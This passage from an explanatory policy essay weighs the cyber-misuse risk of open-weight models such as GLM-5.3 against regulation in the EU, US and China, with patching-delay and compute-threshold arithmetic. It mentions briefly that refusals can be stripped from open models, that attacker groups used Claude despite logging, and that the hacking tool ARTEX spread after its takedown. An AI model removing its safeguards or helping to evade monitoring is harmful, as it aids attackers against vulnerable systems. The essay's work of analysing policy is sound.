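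This would work only if defenders make better use of the models than attackers do. Saxe believes they can, and writes that defenders had so far fixed newly discovered flaws much faster than attackers had exploited them. But Saxe also concedes that the products security teams need to take full advantage of AI don't exist yet. Even once those products are available, a small town's water utility may have nobody to install them.

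The argument also depends on the type of danger. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but protecting people from a new pathogen requires vaccines, tests and factories. A few months' warning helps far less against a pathogen, so someone could reasonably accept the spread of hacking ability and still want to withhold a model that could help build a biological weapon.

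### The facts in dispute

The three positions differ partly because their supporters disagree about what holds attackers back. If attackers mainly lack the skill to find new flaws, a model like GLM-5.3 could make a large difference. But Geller's *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike considers the budget for model use the main barrier to larger AI-run campaigns, ahead of engineering skill. In that case, an open model could do harm simply by being cheap. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) put the cost of running GLM-5.2 at roughly half that of its closed rivals, which would let an attacker with a fixed budget do about twice as much.

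Saxe's and Lambert's arguments also rest on different assumptions about monitoring. If fear of being logged had kept most attackers away from hosted models, a good private model should have changed a lot. The four groups used Claude anyway, which suggests that logging did little to deter them. But they were also careless enough to leave their own servers open. More cautious groups may have avoided Claude for the reason Saxe gives, and may now be using open models without anyone noticing.

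A third disagreement is over how much safer a delay makes people, which depends on how quickly they install repairs. Suppose that defenders fix half of the remaining vulnerable systems every h months. After a delay of L months, the share still vulnerable is

0.5^(L/h)

AISI measured a lag of four to seven months for recent open models on cybersecurity. If the share of systems still vulnerable halves every two months, a four-month delay would leave a quarter of them vulnerable. If it halves every six months, the same delay would leave 63%. Z.ai's two-week delay would leave 84% vulnerable even at the faster rate. Finding flaws faster doesn't help if repairs can't keep up, and Uren's newsletter reported in July that the Linux project had disclosed 442 vulnerabilities in three days, probably found with AI.

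People also disagree about what would show that the warnings about open models were wrong. Lambert treats the warnings as a prediction of severe new harm, which would be refuted if enough time passed without it. Some who gave those warnings expected a costly and unstable period, which is closer to what Lambert now expects as well. After October, Lambert distinguished between technology companies having to work much harder, which had arguably begun by then, and public infrastructure failing. A fair test would need a date and a level of damage that both sides accept beforehand, and would need to allow for attacks in which nobody identifies the model used.

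### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts developers that publish a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence from preparing some of the technical documentation, unless the model poses "systemic risk". Developers of models that pose systemic risk must test them, including with adversarial attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft, whether or not they publish the weights.

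The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate of the total is six times the number of parameters used per token, times the number of training tokens. A sparse model that uses 40 billion parameters at a time and trains on 30 trillion tokens would need

6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²⁴

That is below the threshold, regardless of how many experts the model stores. The European Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users, so a capable sparse model may still be designated.

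In August 2026, the Commission gained the power under the Act to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Neither a withdrawal nor a recall would stop downloaded copies from working.

These duties also don't usually pass to someone who removes a model's refusals. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a person who modifies a model as its new provider only if the change takes more than about a third of the computation used to train the original. Anthropic's 2,200 GPU hours on GLM-5.3 would be very roughly 3 × 10²¹ calculations, about a thousandth of what the guidelines would require for a model at the systemic-risk threshold.

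### The United States

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The report assessed marginal risk and found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government keep collecting evidence and prepare to act if the risks grew. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further and encouraged open-weight models. CAISI's later tests of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 resemble the monitoring the NTIA proposed.

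California came closer to a binding rule in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down. The legislature limited the requirement to copies under the developer's control, conceding that nobody could shut down the rest. The governor vetoed the bill.

By July 2026 the federal government was more hostile to Chinese open models, though it publicly complained more about copying than misuse. Uren reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi K3, of secretly distilling American models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and additions to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to named organisations, would be "on the table". Uren expected some Chinese companies to be listed but argued against banning foreign open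 models, because American companies found them useful.

The Entity List can make it harder for a company to buy American chips and so to train its next model, but it doesn't stop anyone from running models the company has already released. The Commerce Department added Zhipu, as Z.ai is known in China, to the list in January 2025, well before the company released GLM-5.2 and Hugging Face used it. Sanctions could also make American websites and hosting firms stop dealing with a developer, but they would work poorly against a file that thousands of people already have. Stopping distillation might not slow the developers much either, since Dean Ball of OpenAI and Lambert both doubted that distillation explained Kimi K3's performance.

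### China

Chinese companies make most of the strongest open models, so China could restrict their release. Uren reported in July that Beijing was considering export controls, and suspected that a government so concerned with order would not long tolerate increasingly dangerous models with removable safeguards.

China's commerce ministry published a draft export-control list on 16 October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft lists 23 AI technologies and covers deploying restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according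 to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

The exemption means that the draft does not apply to GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. For a new model, even a simplified licence would let officials object before the weights are released, the last point at which a government can prevent copying. It is unclear how strict officials would be, because Chinese companies have used open releases to win acceptance abroad and the government has promoted AI as a global public good.

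### Enforcing rules against existing copies

ARTEX, the program Vapor Panda used, kept spreading after it was removed from GitHub, the main site for sharing code. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 exposed control panels, of which 7,596, or 90%, first appeared after the removal. The researchers counted internet addresses, so one user who changed address could appear more than once, and an installation isn't an attack. The case is only a rough guide to what would happen if a site removed a leading model's weights, which are far larger and so harder to pass around.

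Governments can still prosecute people who use these tools to break into computers, since that is a crime regardless of which model they used, but prosecution takes time. In July 2026 a British court sentenced two members of the hacking group Scattered Spider to five and a half years in prison each for their part in a 2024 attack on London's transport authority.
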